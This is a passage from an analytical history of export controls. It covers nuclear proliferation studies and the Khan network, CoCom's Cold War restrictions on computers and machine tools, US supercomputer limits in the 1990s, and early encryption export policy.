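Matthew Kroenig, another political scientist, studied a much narrower category that he calls sensitive nuclear assistance. It covers help with designing or building weapons, transfers of significant quantities of weapons-grade material, and help with building enrichment or reprocessing plants. He identified 12 recipients and found that they were significantly more likely to acquire nuclear weapons, after allowing for other differences between countries. France's help to Israel from the late 1950s is a clear example. With only 12 recipients,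 however, a few cases can greatly change the estimated effect.

Fuhrmann included Kroenig's measure in his own models and found no consistent effect on whether a country *started* a weapons programme. This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because a government that asks for a reprocessing plant may already have decided that it wants a bomb. The plant would then affect its chance of success more than its ambitions.

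The most serious objection to the 11% figure is again that the ambition for weapons may cause the agreements, since governments that secretly want weapons have a reason to sign civilian ones. Fuhrmann's finding that states pursuing weapons receive more technology makes this more plausible. He counts only agreements signed before the recorded start of a weapons programme, but historians disagree about when programmes started. One of his two sources dates Iran's programme to 1985, while the other lists an earlier one from 1974 to 1978. The second source also lists programmes in Sweden, Taiwan, Romania and Yugoslavia that the first leaves out. Also, a signed agreement may never lead to a delivery. Miller points out that more than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began to build a power reactor.

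Miller instead counted power reactors and found 28 countries that had one operating or under construction between 1945 and 2009 and never pursued nuclear weapons. He also compared the annual chance of starting a weapons programme from 1954 to 2000. The last column is calculated from his percentages.

| Country's situation | Annual chance of starting | Country-years observed | Programmes started |
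|---|---|---|---|
| No power reactor operating | 0.25% | 5,606 | 14 |
| Power reactor operating | 0.17% | 592 | 1 |
| None operating or under construction | 0.20% | 5,418 | 11 |
| One operating or under construction | 0.51% | 780 | 4 |

The second comparison is weak evidence that reactors lead to bombs, because it depends on only four weapons programmes. One is Iran's, which began while work on its reactor was suspended. When Miller allowed for wealth and industry, countries with reactors had 1.4 times the odds of starting a weapons programme, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Countries with substantial industry had about seven times the odds. Among countries that did pursue weapons, four of the nine with a nuclear energy programme succeeded, compared with three of the eight without one.

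Miller acknowledges that such rare events make a real effect hard to detect. His results are stronger evidence against a close link between power stations and bombs than against a modest one. They are also compatible with a weaker version of Fuhrmann's argument, because the two measured different things. A foreign-supplied power station usually comes with inspectors and a continuing need for foreign fuel, whereas a scientist trained abroad can go home and work on anything. The Soviet Union trained North Korean nuclear scientists from the late 1950s, and North Korea later built its own plutonium reactor in secret.

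### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan built a business that avoided the suppliers' rules by using firms that did not ask permission to export, or that worked in countries where they did not need it. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch contractor to Urenco, a European enrichment company. He returned to Pakistan in the mid-1970s with designs for the gas centrifuges Urenco used for enrichment and the names of Urenco's suppliers. Pakistan bought parts from many European firms, often legally, because control lists covered complete centrifuges better than their components.

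Khan and his associates later used the same contacts to sell designs and parts to Iran from 1987 and to Libya from 1997. North Korea also obtained centrifuge technology in the 1990s. Iraq received an offer in 1990 but suspected a trap. The network used middlemen in Europe and Dubai, and by the early 2000s a factory in Malaysia was making parts for it. How much the Pakistani government knew is still disputed, so a researcher can reasonably classify these sales as either smuggling or state assistance.

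Libya ordered something close to a turnkey factory, the channel the Defense Science Board had ranked as most effective. It received some complete centrifuges, a large stock of parts and documents on weapon design, and it ordered 10,000 centrifuges of a more advanced type. Its engineers assembled only a few small test installations, which they later dismantled and stored, and they never produced enriched uranium for a bomb. Important parts had not arrived, and Libya could not make them itself.

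In an interview with MIT News (*3 Questions*), the nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp named Libya as a country whose political and bureaucratic institutions held back its programme. Pakistan started from the same European designs and succeeded. It had Khan, many trained engineers and a government that kept the project going for years, while Libya had mostly equipment in crates. Iran had a much larger scientific base than Libya and eventually built its own machines, but it did not begin enriching uranium at its main plant until almost twenty years after its first purchase.

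American and British intelligence agencies had recruited informants inside the network. In October 2003, acting on the informants' information, authorities diverted the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship bound for Libya, to an Italian port and found thousands of centrifuge parts. Libya had already been negotiating secretly with Britain and the United States, and in December it agreed to give up its programme. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004. The president pardoned Khan, who still spent the next five years under house arrest.

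Export licensing had done little to catch the network directly, but it had forced Libya to use middlemen, who charged high prices and delivered late, and some of whom talked to the CIA.

### Kemp's case against supply controls

*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argues that nearly any state could now develop a basic centrifuge without controlled imports or foreign help such as Khan's, and could probably hide the work. The design dates from the 1960s. Building one then required advanced tools, but ordinary industry has long had better ones. Kemp therefore wants governments to pay more attention to why states want nuclear weapons.

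He bases this on the history of some twenty national centrifuge programmes, interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, and once-secret American and British studies. According to the news site Nextgov's *Expert: Curbing Tech Transfers Isn't Stopping Nuclear Proliferation* (2014), he counted 14 countries that had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. He says the technical barrier disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s.

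This is strong evidence that a competent state can do it, but weaker evidence about the states that controls usually target, because many of the successful countries had good engineers and no need to hide from intelligence agencies. Kemp concedes that Libya, and possibly Iraq, could not manage the necessary research, and that technology controls can make such weaknesses worse.

Defenders of controls reply that delay is worthwhile even if the programme eventually succeeds. *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies* (Gallagher, Rand and colleagues, 2023) reviewed attempts to restrict weapons of mass destruction since the Cold War and concluded that denying technology "slowed but rarely stopped" determined states, and also encouraged them to develop their own.

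The dates in Fuhrmann's thesis are roughly what one would expect if that were true. Britain needed about five years to get a bomb, France six and China nine. Pakistan needed 15, and North Korea took 26 from the start of its programme to its first test in 2006. But Pakistan and North Korea were also much poorer than Britain or France, and South Africa, working in isolation, took only about five years on one set of dates. Nobody has a good estimate of how much delay the restrictions caused.

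Pakistan's case shows why it is so hard to estimate how much export restrictions delay a weapons program. France agreed to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant, then stopped the deal in 1978 under American pressure. By then Pakistan was already working on Khan's centrifuges. Losing the French plant may have delayed the bomb only a little if the centrifuges were going to produce one sooner anyway.

Controls can also make a weapons programme easier to detect. A country that builds power stations deals with foreign firms and admits inspectors, and each contact gives intelligence agencies another chance to notice suspicious activity. But a government can avoid these contacts by working in secret. Miller describes how Iraq switched to covert enrichment after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981. Two years later, the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme and judged that Iraq would need a foreign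 reactor to get a bomb by the 1990s. By the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq was probably a few years from a crude weapon.

Export controls therefore do most to expose a state that still needs to buy from abroad. Iran was such a state, although it was an opposition group that publicly revealed its secret sites in 2002. After IAEA inspections, UN sanctions and years of negotiation, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran then gradually reduced its compliance. The time that controls gained was useful only as long as the governments could keep to a settlement.

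### Nine nuclear states instead of twenty-five

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 might have them in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today: the five that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built a handful and dismantled them. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory.

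Kennedy was describing what might happen if governments did nothing, so the low number of nuclear-armed states does not make his warning foolish. The Federation of American Scientists credits concerted American action for that low number, but export controls were only one part of this effort, along with promises to defend allies, threats to abandon them and diplomatic pressure.

Supply controls cannot explain much of the restraint shown by countries that could have built a bomb. Japan and West Germany had the industry and the money. Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges, according to Kemp, but went no further. He thinks most such countries valued good relations with the United States and other trading partners more than a bomb they had no pressing need for. American protection also reduced that need. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) warns that allies are losing confidence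 in that protection and may seek their own weapons. If they do, controls on parts will probably not delay the most advanced of them for long.

South Korea and Taiwan both had weapons programmes in the 1970s, and it is hard to separate the effect of export restrictions there from that of other American pressure. The United States worked to keep reprocessing technology from them, but it was also their protector and an important source of nuclear fuel, and it could threaten to withdraw both. Civilian trade helped here in the way that the officials of 1957 had hoped, because a country that depends on imported fuel has more to lose from sanctions than one with no reactors. By 2017, 31 countries ran nuclear power programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common kind of reactor, and 11 of those 12 belonged to the suppliers' group.

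The effect of the treaty norm is also hard to isolate, because countries that do not want nuclear weapons are the most willing to promise not to build them. Iraq, Libya and North Korea all pursued weapons while they were members, though their membership gave inspectors a legal right to look and other governments grounds for sanctions.

Supply controls therefore probably mattered a great deal only for a fairly small group of governments that wanted the bomb but lacked the industry to make it. Libya is the clearest case, though even there the controls worked together with poor management and an offer of better relations with the West.

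### Access, possession, production and use

Nuclear power and nuclear weapons have spread to very different extents, despite their common technology.

| Stage | Nuclear power | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Countries without reactors can import nuclear electricity, as Italy does from France | Allies can rely on American weapons, and several host them under American custody |
| Possession | 31 countries had operating programmes in 2017, 63 years after the first power reactor joined a grid | Nine countries have them, 81 years after the first test |
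| Production | Firms from five countries designed and built most reactors; 12 countries made fuel rods for the most common type | Ten countries have built them; others could make the material and chose not to |

The access row helps explain the others. West Germany could get much of the security of a bomb without building one, just as an Italian factory can run on nuclear electricity without a reactor in Italy. But in both cases the supplier can withdraw the service.

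Countries that acquire nuclear technology do not always put it to effective use. Austria and the Philippines each built a nuclear power station but never switched it on. A military also needs aircraft or missiles to carry a bomb, and a separate group of supplier countries, the Missile Technology Control Regime, tries to restrict the spread of missiles. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006 but needed about another decade of missile tests before it could plausibly threaten the American mainland.

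## Western computers and machine tools in the Soviet bloc

The nuclear suppliers' rules cover a fairly narrow range of plants and materials. During the Cold War, Western governments also restricted a much wider range of ordinary industrial goods, including computers and machine tools (the lathes, grinders and milling machines that cut metal into parts). The main target of these restrictions was the Soviet Union, which had excellent scientists, a large industry and a government willing to pay high prices for equipment its armed forces needed.

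### How CoCom worked

From 1949 the United States and its allies coordinated these restrictions through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. The Office of Technology Assessment (1979), which advised the US Congress, describes the committee in *Multilateral Export Control Policy*. CoCom began work in Paris in January 1950 with seven members. West Germany, Canada, Norway and Denmark joined within months, and Japan joined in 1953. By 1989 it had 17 members. Sweden and Switzerland stayed out but usually cooperated informally.

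CoCom had no treaty and probably no written founding agreement, so its members had no legal duty to follow its decisions. According to a 1984 press article, *Cocom Feuds Over Trade to East Bloc*, Washington dropped a plan to give it treaty status after West European delegates warned that their parliaments would refuse. In the early years, American aid helped hold the group together. In 1949, US aid to Western Europe was almost $6.3 billion, while the region's total trade with Eastern Europe was worth about $1.8 billion. In the Battle Act of 1951, the United States threatened to cut off aid to countries that exported restricted goods. No president ever cut off aid under the act, and by 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid.

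The members agreed on three lists, covering weapons, nuclear items and industrial goods. They argued mostly about the industrial list, which had three parts. Members embargoed goods in the first part, limited sales of goods in the second, and monitored how buyers used goods in the third.

A government that wanted to let a firm sell an embargoed item had to ask the other CoCom members for an exception, and any one of them could refuse. CoCom turned down only 12 of 1,380 requests in 1974 and 31 of 1,087 in 1977. The United States objected to 30 of those 31. Firms and governments probably didn't submit requests they expected to fail, so these figures understate how many sales the embargo prevented.

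The United States also submitted about half of the requests for exceptions, largely because its firms led the world in computers. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. Computers made up 63% of the 1977 total according to the official percentage, but 79% when calculated from the official dollar amounts.

Each government licensed and policed its own exporters, some more carefully than others. According to *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*, a 1987 study by a panel of the US National Academies, few members investigated buyers before or after a sale, and surveillance of exports to countries outside CoCom was the weakest part of the system. In 1983, for example, West German customs officers in Hamburg seized parts of an American VAX computer. A dealer had bought the computer through a company in South Africa and was sending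 it to the Soviet Union. Only the United States required buyers to get its permission before re-exporting goods, and its allies would not help enforce this rule.

### Copying the IBM System/360

In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could run the same programs. A customer could buy a larger machine without rewriting its software. Soviet institutes were then building several incompatible computers, with little software for any of them. In the late 1960s the Soviet government decided to build its own family modeled on the System/360, and brought its East European allies into the project.

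The main attraction of copying IBM's System/360 was its software. A machine that used the same instructions could run programs that IBM and its customers had spent years writing. Some Soviet designers objected but lost the argument, including Sergei Lebedev, whose BESM-6 was a successful original design. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) dates the start of work on the resulting Ryad series to 1969 and describes the series as essentially the whole Soviet and East European effort in general-purpose computers.

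The first Ryads went into production in 1972, about seven years after IBM delivered its first System/360s. By then IBM was already selling the next family, the System/370. The Ryads that copied the System/370 began to appear around 1977, about six years after the original. The Soviet bloc, by copying, therefore stayed about six or seven years behind IBM.

The Bucy panel had already judged reverse engineering a poor way to learn design. The CIA's *Longer Leadtimes*, a study of how slowly Soviet industry used imported technology, adds that engineers who study foreign equipment without having done the design work may be unable to develop it further. The Ryad engineers also had to build IBM's design from components that Soviet-bloc factories could produce, and the bloc's chips were well behind American ones.

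Soviet customers also got less out of their computers. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* attributes this to poor installation, slow maintenance and manufacturers' lack of interest in users' opinions. IBM leased many of its computers and lost income if a dissatisfied customer returned one, whereas a Soviet factory had met its target once it shipped the machine. Galeev and Sastry write in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that Soviet-made computers seldom sold even in other Eastern bloc countries.

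It is hard to say how much of the seven-year gap CoCom caused. Its members could restrict sales of complete computers and chip-making equipment, but IBM published manuals that explained how its machines behaved. The controls therefore probably delayed Soviet components more than the overall design of Soviet computers. Even so, firms based in the United States and West Germany helped to build the Soviet Union's most advanced chip factory despite the controls.

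### Toshiba, Kongsberg and Soviet submarines

Some of the machine tools that worried American officials were exported legally. In 1972 the Nixon administration let the American company Bryant Grinder sell the Soviet Union machines for grinding precision ball bearings. The machines probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno 2025), a study of CoCom's lessons for current policy.

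The best-known illegal sale involved machines for shaping propellers. When a propeller turns quickly, the pressure on parts of its blades can fall so low that bubbles form in the water. The bubbles collapse noisily, and an enemy can hear them from far away. A more accurately shaped propeller can turn faster before this happens.

In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese firm Toshiba, agreed to sell the Soviet Union four large computer-controlled milling machines that moved along nine axes and could cut propeller blades. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, an arms maker owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the controls. The machines reached a Leningrad shipyard in 1983, and four smaller five-axis machines followed in 1984.

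The companies got the equipment through licensing by describing it falsely. Galeev and Sastry report that the Japanese trade ministry recorded the machines as older models outside the CoCom lists, while the Norwegian ministry recorded spare parts for a civilian plant. The suppliers also updated and adjusted the software at the Soviet site. Toshiba had turned down earlier Soviet requests, but according to Lind and Mastanduno it changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment.

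Kazuo Kumagai, who had worked in Moscow for a Japanese trading company involved in the deal, wrote to CoCom about it in December 1985. Toshiba Machine denied his allegations, and the Japanese government accepted the denial until American officials and a Norwegian police investigation produced more evidence. Lind and Mastanduno give a different account of how the sale came to light, in which American analysts discovered the new propellers in 1987 and an investigation then led to the two firms.

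Newspapers reported the story in March 1987, and members of Congress smashed Toshiba products with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. The following year, according to Marks in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*, Congress barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg from selling to the United States for three years. It also barred Toshiba Machine's parent company, Toshiba, from selling to the US government. The original contract was worth about $17 million, and Marks cites an estimate that the Pentagon might need to spend up to $8 billion on new ways to track the quieter submarines.

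Soviet submarines became quieter, but the Toshiba machines cannot explain all of the improvement. The Victor III class, which was already much quieter than its predecessors, entered service in the late 1970s. The first submarine of the still quieter Akula class was launched in 1984, about a year after the nine-axis machines arrived and long after its designers had started work. Much of a submarine's noise comes from its engines and pumps, which Soviet builders mounted on flexible supports to reduce it. The Soviets also had good reason to make their submarines quieter, because John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist who spied for Moscow from the late 1960s, had revealed how well the Americans could track them.

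The French sales also make it hard to judge the effect of the Toshiba sale. If a Soviet shipyard already had similar machines from France, it could have made good propellers without the Toshiba machines, though these may have let it make them faster and more consistently. The navies' acoustic measurements are mostly still secret, so nobody outside government can say how many decibels quieter the sale made Soviet submarines.

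### Estimates of the delay

Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Defense Department's work on export controls, estimated in 1978 that controls had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years in electronics. That lead also had other causes, such as better American research and a huge civilian market, so the delay attributable to the controls would have been shorter than the two to five years sometimes inferred from his estimate. Philip Hanson, a British economist who studied Soviet imports of technology, judged in 1981 that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development. He had less reason than Mountain to defend the controls, but he did not claim to know how long the delay was.

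Intelligence agencies found that the Soviet Union was getting around the controls on a large scale. The CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982) describes how a Soviet state committee used scarce foreign currency to buy what it legally could, and asked the intelligence services to get the rest. John McMahon, the CIA's deputy director, said the same year that these services had obtained about 75% of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. His figure included information they had collected openly, so the stolen share was smaller.

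Better evidence came from a KGB officer whom French intelligence code-named Farewell. Wallerstein and Snyder recount that he supplied the Soviet shopping list for 1979 to 1981, with the roubles set aside for each item. The US government published a study in 1985 based partly on his documents. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Allies Subsidize Soviet Buildup* (1985), the study found that more than 5,000 Soviet military projects a year had benefited from Western equipment and documents, and that Moscow had budgeted $1.4 billion a year to buy them. But a project might have benefited from only a single useful manual, so the number of projects is a weak measure of how much time the Soviet Union saved.

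Using the Farewell documents, the Defense Department also calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. This is hard to reconcile with Mountain's estimate of five years or less in 1978. The two estimates may refer to different products, or one may refer to laboratory designs and the other to mass production. The department's figures also appeared while it was arguing for tighter controls, which a rapidly shrinking lead helped to justify.

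### The cost to American firms

The National Academies' panel commissioned an estimate of what the controls cost the United States. Finan's *Estimate of Direct Economic Costs Associated with U.S. National Security Controls* put the 1985 cost at $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs.

| Cost in 1985 | Billion dollars |
|---|---|
| Lost sales to Western countries | 5.9 |
| Lost sales to communist countries | 1.4 |
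| Paperwork and other administration | 0.5 |
| Reduced research and development | 0.5 |
| Licences refused | 0.5 |
| Lost profits on exports and foreign sales | 0.5 |

Nearly two-thirds of the cost of the controls came from lost trade with other Western countries, where the controls did the least for security. American firms needed licences for many sales to friendly countries, where customers could often buy the same thing from a European or Japanese firm with less trouble. Finan estimated that 97% of licensed sales went to Western destinations and that 94% involved goods below the highest level of military importance.

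Finan considered his total conservative because it left out long-term effects, such as customers who stopped considering American suppliers. But the total counts lost profits twice, because it adds them to lost sales revenue, which already includes them. A lost sale also costs the economy less than its full price if the workers and materials are used for something else. The Pentagon rejected the panel's conclusions altogether. In the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Curbs Backed* (1987), Stephen Bryen, who was in charge of the Pentagon's export controls, called them "a very effective program" and warned that weakening them would give the Soviets direct access to American technology.

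### Growing lists, leaks and quarrelling allies

Lind and Mastanduno say CoCom showed that control lists tend to grow, that restricted goods get through anyway, and that the effort to restrict them sets allies against one another. They use these lessons to argue that American controls on China are likely to weaken over time.

By one account, export control lists grow because a modern army draws on the whole economy, governments use controls to punish bad behaviour, and politicians don't want to look soft on an enemy. In 1979 Soviet units invaded Afghanistan in trucks from a factory on the Kama River that Western companies had equipped, which caused a scandal in Washington. CoCom's members then agreed to stop requesting exceptions for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the Pentagon insisted on controlling personal computers that, as The Economist pointed out, anyone could buy in a thousand places.

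The number of items on CoCom's list only partly supports this argument. According to estimates reproduced by the Office of Technology Assessment, the list grew from 86 items in 1949 to 285 in early 1952, during the Korean War. It fell to 118 by July 1958 and stood at 149 in 1976. The count is a crude measure, because one item can cover a single rare alloy or a large class of computers. But it suggests the list grew in crises and shrank when relations improved or European governments pressed for more trade. The members added robotics, dry docks and chip-making materials in 1984, then agreed to trim the list in January 1988, less than a year after the Toshiba scandal broke.

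The Western allies' worst quarrel over export controls was about a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. After Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan stopped American firms from supplying equipment for the pipeline, and later extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to foreign firms using American technology. Britain and France ordered companies on their territory to ignore the ban. Margaret Thatcher, usually a close ally of Reagan's, said that Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend".

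This was an American foreign policy sanction, separate from CoCom's embargo. It made allies suspicious of American motives inside CoCom too, but they kept cooperating. In January 1982 CoCom held its first ministerial meeting in 25 years, and over the next few years it modernised its list and its Paris headquarters. The National Academies panel thought this cooperation was possible because the members still agreed that Soviet use of Western technology was a military threat. By 1987 the panel considered CoCom "reasonably effective, albeit imperfect".

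Others rate CoCom higher. Galeev and Sastry say that for practical purposes it worked, despite poor enforcement. Marks says export controls played a critical role in winning the Cold War, and recalls that Russia in 1989 looked to visitors like America in the early 1950s. That resemblance is better evidence of a failing economy than of successful controls, since Soviet shoes and refrigerators were also poor, and CoCom was not the cause.

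A stronger argument for CoCom is that it changed what the Soviet Union could obtain as well as how much it paid. A factory that bought a computer legally could expect spare parts, training and repairs. A factory that received a smuggled one usually had to manage without them. The Toshiba sale was so useful partly because the suppliers kept servicing the machines they had sold.

### Why the Soviet Union got so little from what it obtained

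Lind and Mastanduno nevertheless conclude that the Soviet economy did more than CoCom to hold back Soviet technology. The country had able engineers and reasonable access to Western equipment, but outside the armed forces it was poor at absorbing new technology.

Soviet factory managers had to meet production quotas. Installing a new process meant stopping the old one for a while, which put the quota at risk, and managers gained little if the new process succeeded. The factory also needed unfamiliar parts and materials, which it could not simply order from another firm because planners in Moscow decided who supplied whom. In the West, banks, toy makers and missile factories might all buy a new chip, and their orders paid for the next one. Soviet military laboratories and civilian industry shared little with each other.

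Even enterprises with foreign equipment competed with each other. Galeev and Sastry describe Soviet archival records that show a truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all trying to get the same IBM computer. Ministries asked several intelligence services for the same machine and sometimes bid against one another.

The best evidence for Lind and Mastanduno's view comes from chemicals, where Western firms openly sold the Soviet Union large amounts of equipment. Hanson found that these imports did not make the industry self-sufficient. At one plant, Soviet managers made British exporters rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified both hands, the number of turns and the direction. If the chemical industry made such poor use of technology it could buy, lifting CoCom's embargo would probably not have given the Soviet Union a competitive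 computer industry either.

The comparison is less helpful for weapons. The Soviet armed forces had first claim on the best engineers, materials and imported machines, and could often make good use of just a few machines. A few milling machines in the right shipyard, for example, mattered far more than in an ordinary factory. Controls on specialised equipment could therefore delay particular weapons, even if they made little difference to the wider economy.

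### The 1990s and high-performance computers

CoCom lost its purpose when the Soviet Union collapsed, and it closed in March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began in 1996. It has 42 members, including Russia but not China, and covers conventional weapons as well as dual-use goods. The arrangement names no target country. Members agree on a common control list and exchange information about sales, but each decides for itself what to license, and none can veto another's exports. Since its relations with the West broke down, Russia has used its membership to obstruct updates to the list.

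The United States kept its own controls on powerful computers. It rated them in Mtops, millions of theoretical operations per second. For a machine with n identical processors that share a memory, the formula was

rating = R × (1/3 + W/96) × (1 + 0.75(n − 1))

R is the number of operations, in millions, that one processor could in theory perform each second, and W is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The first bracket equals one at 64 bits and two-thirds at 32 bits. Each processor after the first counts for three-quarters as much, because processors lose some time coordinating.

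In the early 1990s American rules treated a machine rated at 195 Mtops as a supercomputer. The government raised this to 1,500 in 1994. In January 1996 it sorted countries into four groups, with different limits for each. The third group contained about 50 countries, including Russia, China, India and Pakistan. Exporters needed a licence to sell them computers above these limits:

| Limit announced | Civilian buyers, Mtops | Military buyers, Mtops |
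|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold in six years, doubling on average about every 15 months. Officials had little choice but to raise it, because ordinary computers kept reaching the old limits. For example, a bank's office server with eight 64-bit processors, each rated at 1,000 Mtops, would be rated at 6,250 Mtops, just under the 1996 civilian limit. If the next processors were twice as fast, the new server would be rated at 12,500 Mtops, and the exporter would need a licence to sell it to the same bank for the same work.

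By 1999 the export limits affected desktop computers. Apple's new Power Mac G4 exceeded 2,000 Mtops, and the higher limits that had been announced were not yet fully in force, so for a few months the government placed restrictions on exporting it to the third group of countries. Apple made a television advertisement about the restrictions, in which tanks surrounded the computer.

Clustering was harder to deal with than faster processors. A buyer could order twenty of the eight-processor servers without a licence, because each was within the limit, and connect them with ordinary network cables to reach a combined theoretical speed of 125,000 Mtops. Engineers at NASA had demonstrated the method in 1994 by building Beowulf, a cheap parallel computer, from 16 ordinary PC processors. Clusters were slow at problems in which the processors constantly had to exchange results, including some weapons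 simulations, but very useful for work that could be divided into separate pieces. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, concluded that controls based on the speed of single machines no longer worked, largely because of clustering.

The different limits for civilian and military buyers also depended on exporters knowing who their customers were. In 1996 Silicon Graphics sold four computers to one of Russia's two nuclear weapons laboratories without a licence, and IBM computers reached the other. An IBM subsidiary later pleaded guilty and paid an $8.5 million fine.

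### From access to effective use

Soviet citizens had little access to computers, partly because officials, according to the CIA, worried that people might use them for political opposition or that the state might lose control of information. But organisations that Moscow favoured could obtain most kinds of Western computer or machine tool within a few years, legally or illegally, though usually in small numbers and at a high price.

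Production lagged further behind. The Soviet bloc could build its own version of an IBM computer six or seven years after the original. The Soviet Union made very large numbers of simple machine tools but still wanted foreign ones for the most demanding work. The armed forces used what they got fairly effectively, but civilian industry mostly did not.

The embargo had also protected the Ryad factories from competition, much as Britain's ban on exporting machinery had helped machine builders on the continent. When Russian customers could freely order Western personal computers in the 1990s, few wanted a Ryad, and production collapsed.

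## Encryption software: from munition to mass-market product

In the 1990s, Russians could freely order Western personal computers capable of running encryption software, most of which the United States still classed as a munition. Encryption turns a readable message into one that looks like nonsense to anyone without the right key. The key is a number, stored as a string of binary digits, or bits. Encryption is strong if nobody without the key can recover the message in a practical amount of time, even if they know exactly how the method works.

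*Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a federal appeals court decision from the Ninth Circuit, quotes a State Department official on why the government controlled encryption. He feared that its spread would help foreign intelligence targets keep vital information from the United States, and he mentioned armies, terrorists and drug smugglers. The US government had worried about what buyers might build with machine tools, but its concern with encryption was losing the ability to intercept communications. Controls could therefore serve their purpose even if the most capable adversaries already had good ciphers, as long as most foreign companies and officials used weak encryption or none.

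### Public-key cryptography

In 1971 IBM completed a cipher with a 128-bit key, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. After discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, IBM offered the government a version with a 56-bit key. That version became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the federal standard for unclassified data. Manufacturers would build DES into equipment for sale abroad, and critics suspected that the NSA therefore wanted a cipher it could break.

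Two people who use DES need the same key, so they must first find a safe way to share it. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, both then at Stanford, published a solution. Van Oorschot's *Public Key Cryptography's Impact on Society* recounts that their paper introduced public-key cryptography and a method by which two strangers can agree on a secret key while others listen.

The method works with remainders. Suppose Alice and Bob openly agree on the prime number 29 and the base 2. Alice secretly chooses 5, divides 2⁵ by 29 and sends Bob the remainder, 3. Bob secretly chooses 12, does the same with 2¹² and sends back 7. Each then raises the number received to the power of their own secret:

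7⁵ mod 29 = 3¹² mod 29 = 16

Both now have the key, 16, which neither of them sent. An eavesdropper has seen 29, 2, 3 and 7, and must work out one of the secret powers. That is easy with such small numbers, but nobody knows a practical way to do it on an ordinary computer when the prime has many hundreds of digits.

A competent programmer could use this method after reading the paper. In 1977 Hellman was in a dispute with the NSA over DES. SciLogs' *The Professor vs. the NSA* describes how he and Diffie faced the possibility that American arms-export law covered mathematical ideas. They and academics elsewhere kept publishing.

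### Keys of 40, 56 and 128 bits

A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. The last column of the table is based on 90 billion attempts a second, roughly the speed of a machine that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built in 1998.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try every key |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
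| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ years |

Someone who tries every possible key will, on average, find the right one halfway through. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, took about eight days to break a 40-bit message from Netscape's web browser, using the idle time of some 120 workstations and a few larger computers. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke another 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 computers.

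DES lasted a little longer. In June 1997 volunteers pooling their computers over the internet found a 56-bit key less than five months after a security company offered a prize for it. In July 1998 the foundation's machine, which cost less than $250,000, found a key in 56 hours. Six months later the machine and about 100,000 volunteers' computers together found one in just over 22 hours.

A longer key adds almost no work for the user. If code-breakers' computers doubled in speed every 18 months, they would need 108 years to make up for the extra 72 bits in a 128-bit key compared with DES. As computers got faster, a fixed limit of 40 bits gave foreign customers less protection every year.

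These comparisons apply only to ciphers that an attacker has to break by trying keys. Attackers can use mathematical shortcuts against public-key systems, so those systems need much longer keys. For example, a 512-bit public key is far weaker than a 128-bit secret key.

### Export permission in return for spare keys

Until late 1996, firms generally applied to the State Department to export encryption, and the NSA advised on the applications. The Congressional Research Service notes that arms-export law did not require officials to consider foreign availability, and did not let exporters challenge in court a product's classification as a munition. The department generally allowed exports of products with 40-bit keys. It also let firms export some DES software to financial institutions and American-controlled subsidiaries.

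In November 1996 President Clinton moved export control of non-military encryption to the Commerce Department. *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), issued by the department's Bureau of Export Administration, allowed companies to export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop or market products with key recovery. With key recovery, an approved agent typically holds a spare key so officials with legal authority can read a message without the user's knowledge. Companies had to submit a business plan, and the bureau reviewed their progress every six months. The government was thus using export permission to influence the design of products that Americans also used at home, where no law restricted encryption.

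Clinton also declared that exporting encryption could do harm even if comparable foreign products existed, and exempted it from the usual rules on foreign availability. This had some logic, because a strong Finnish program that a few thousand people bought was a much smaller problem for the NSA than strong encryption in every copy of an American browser.

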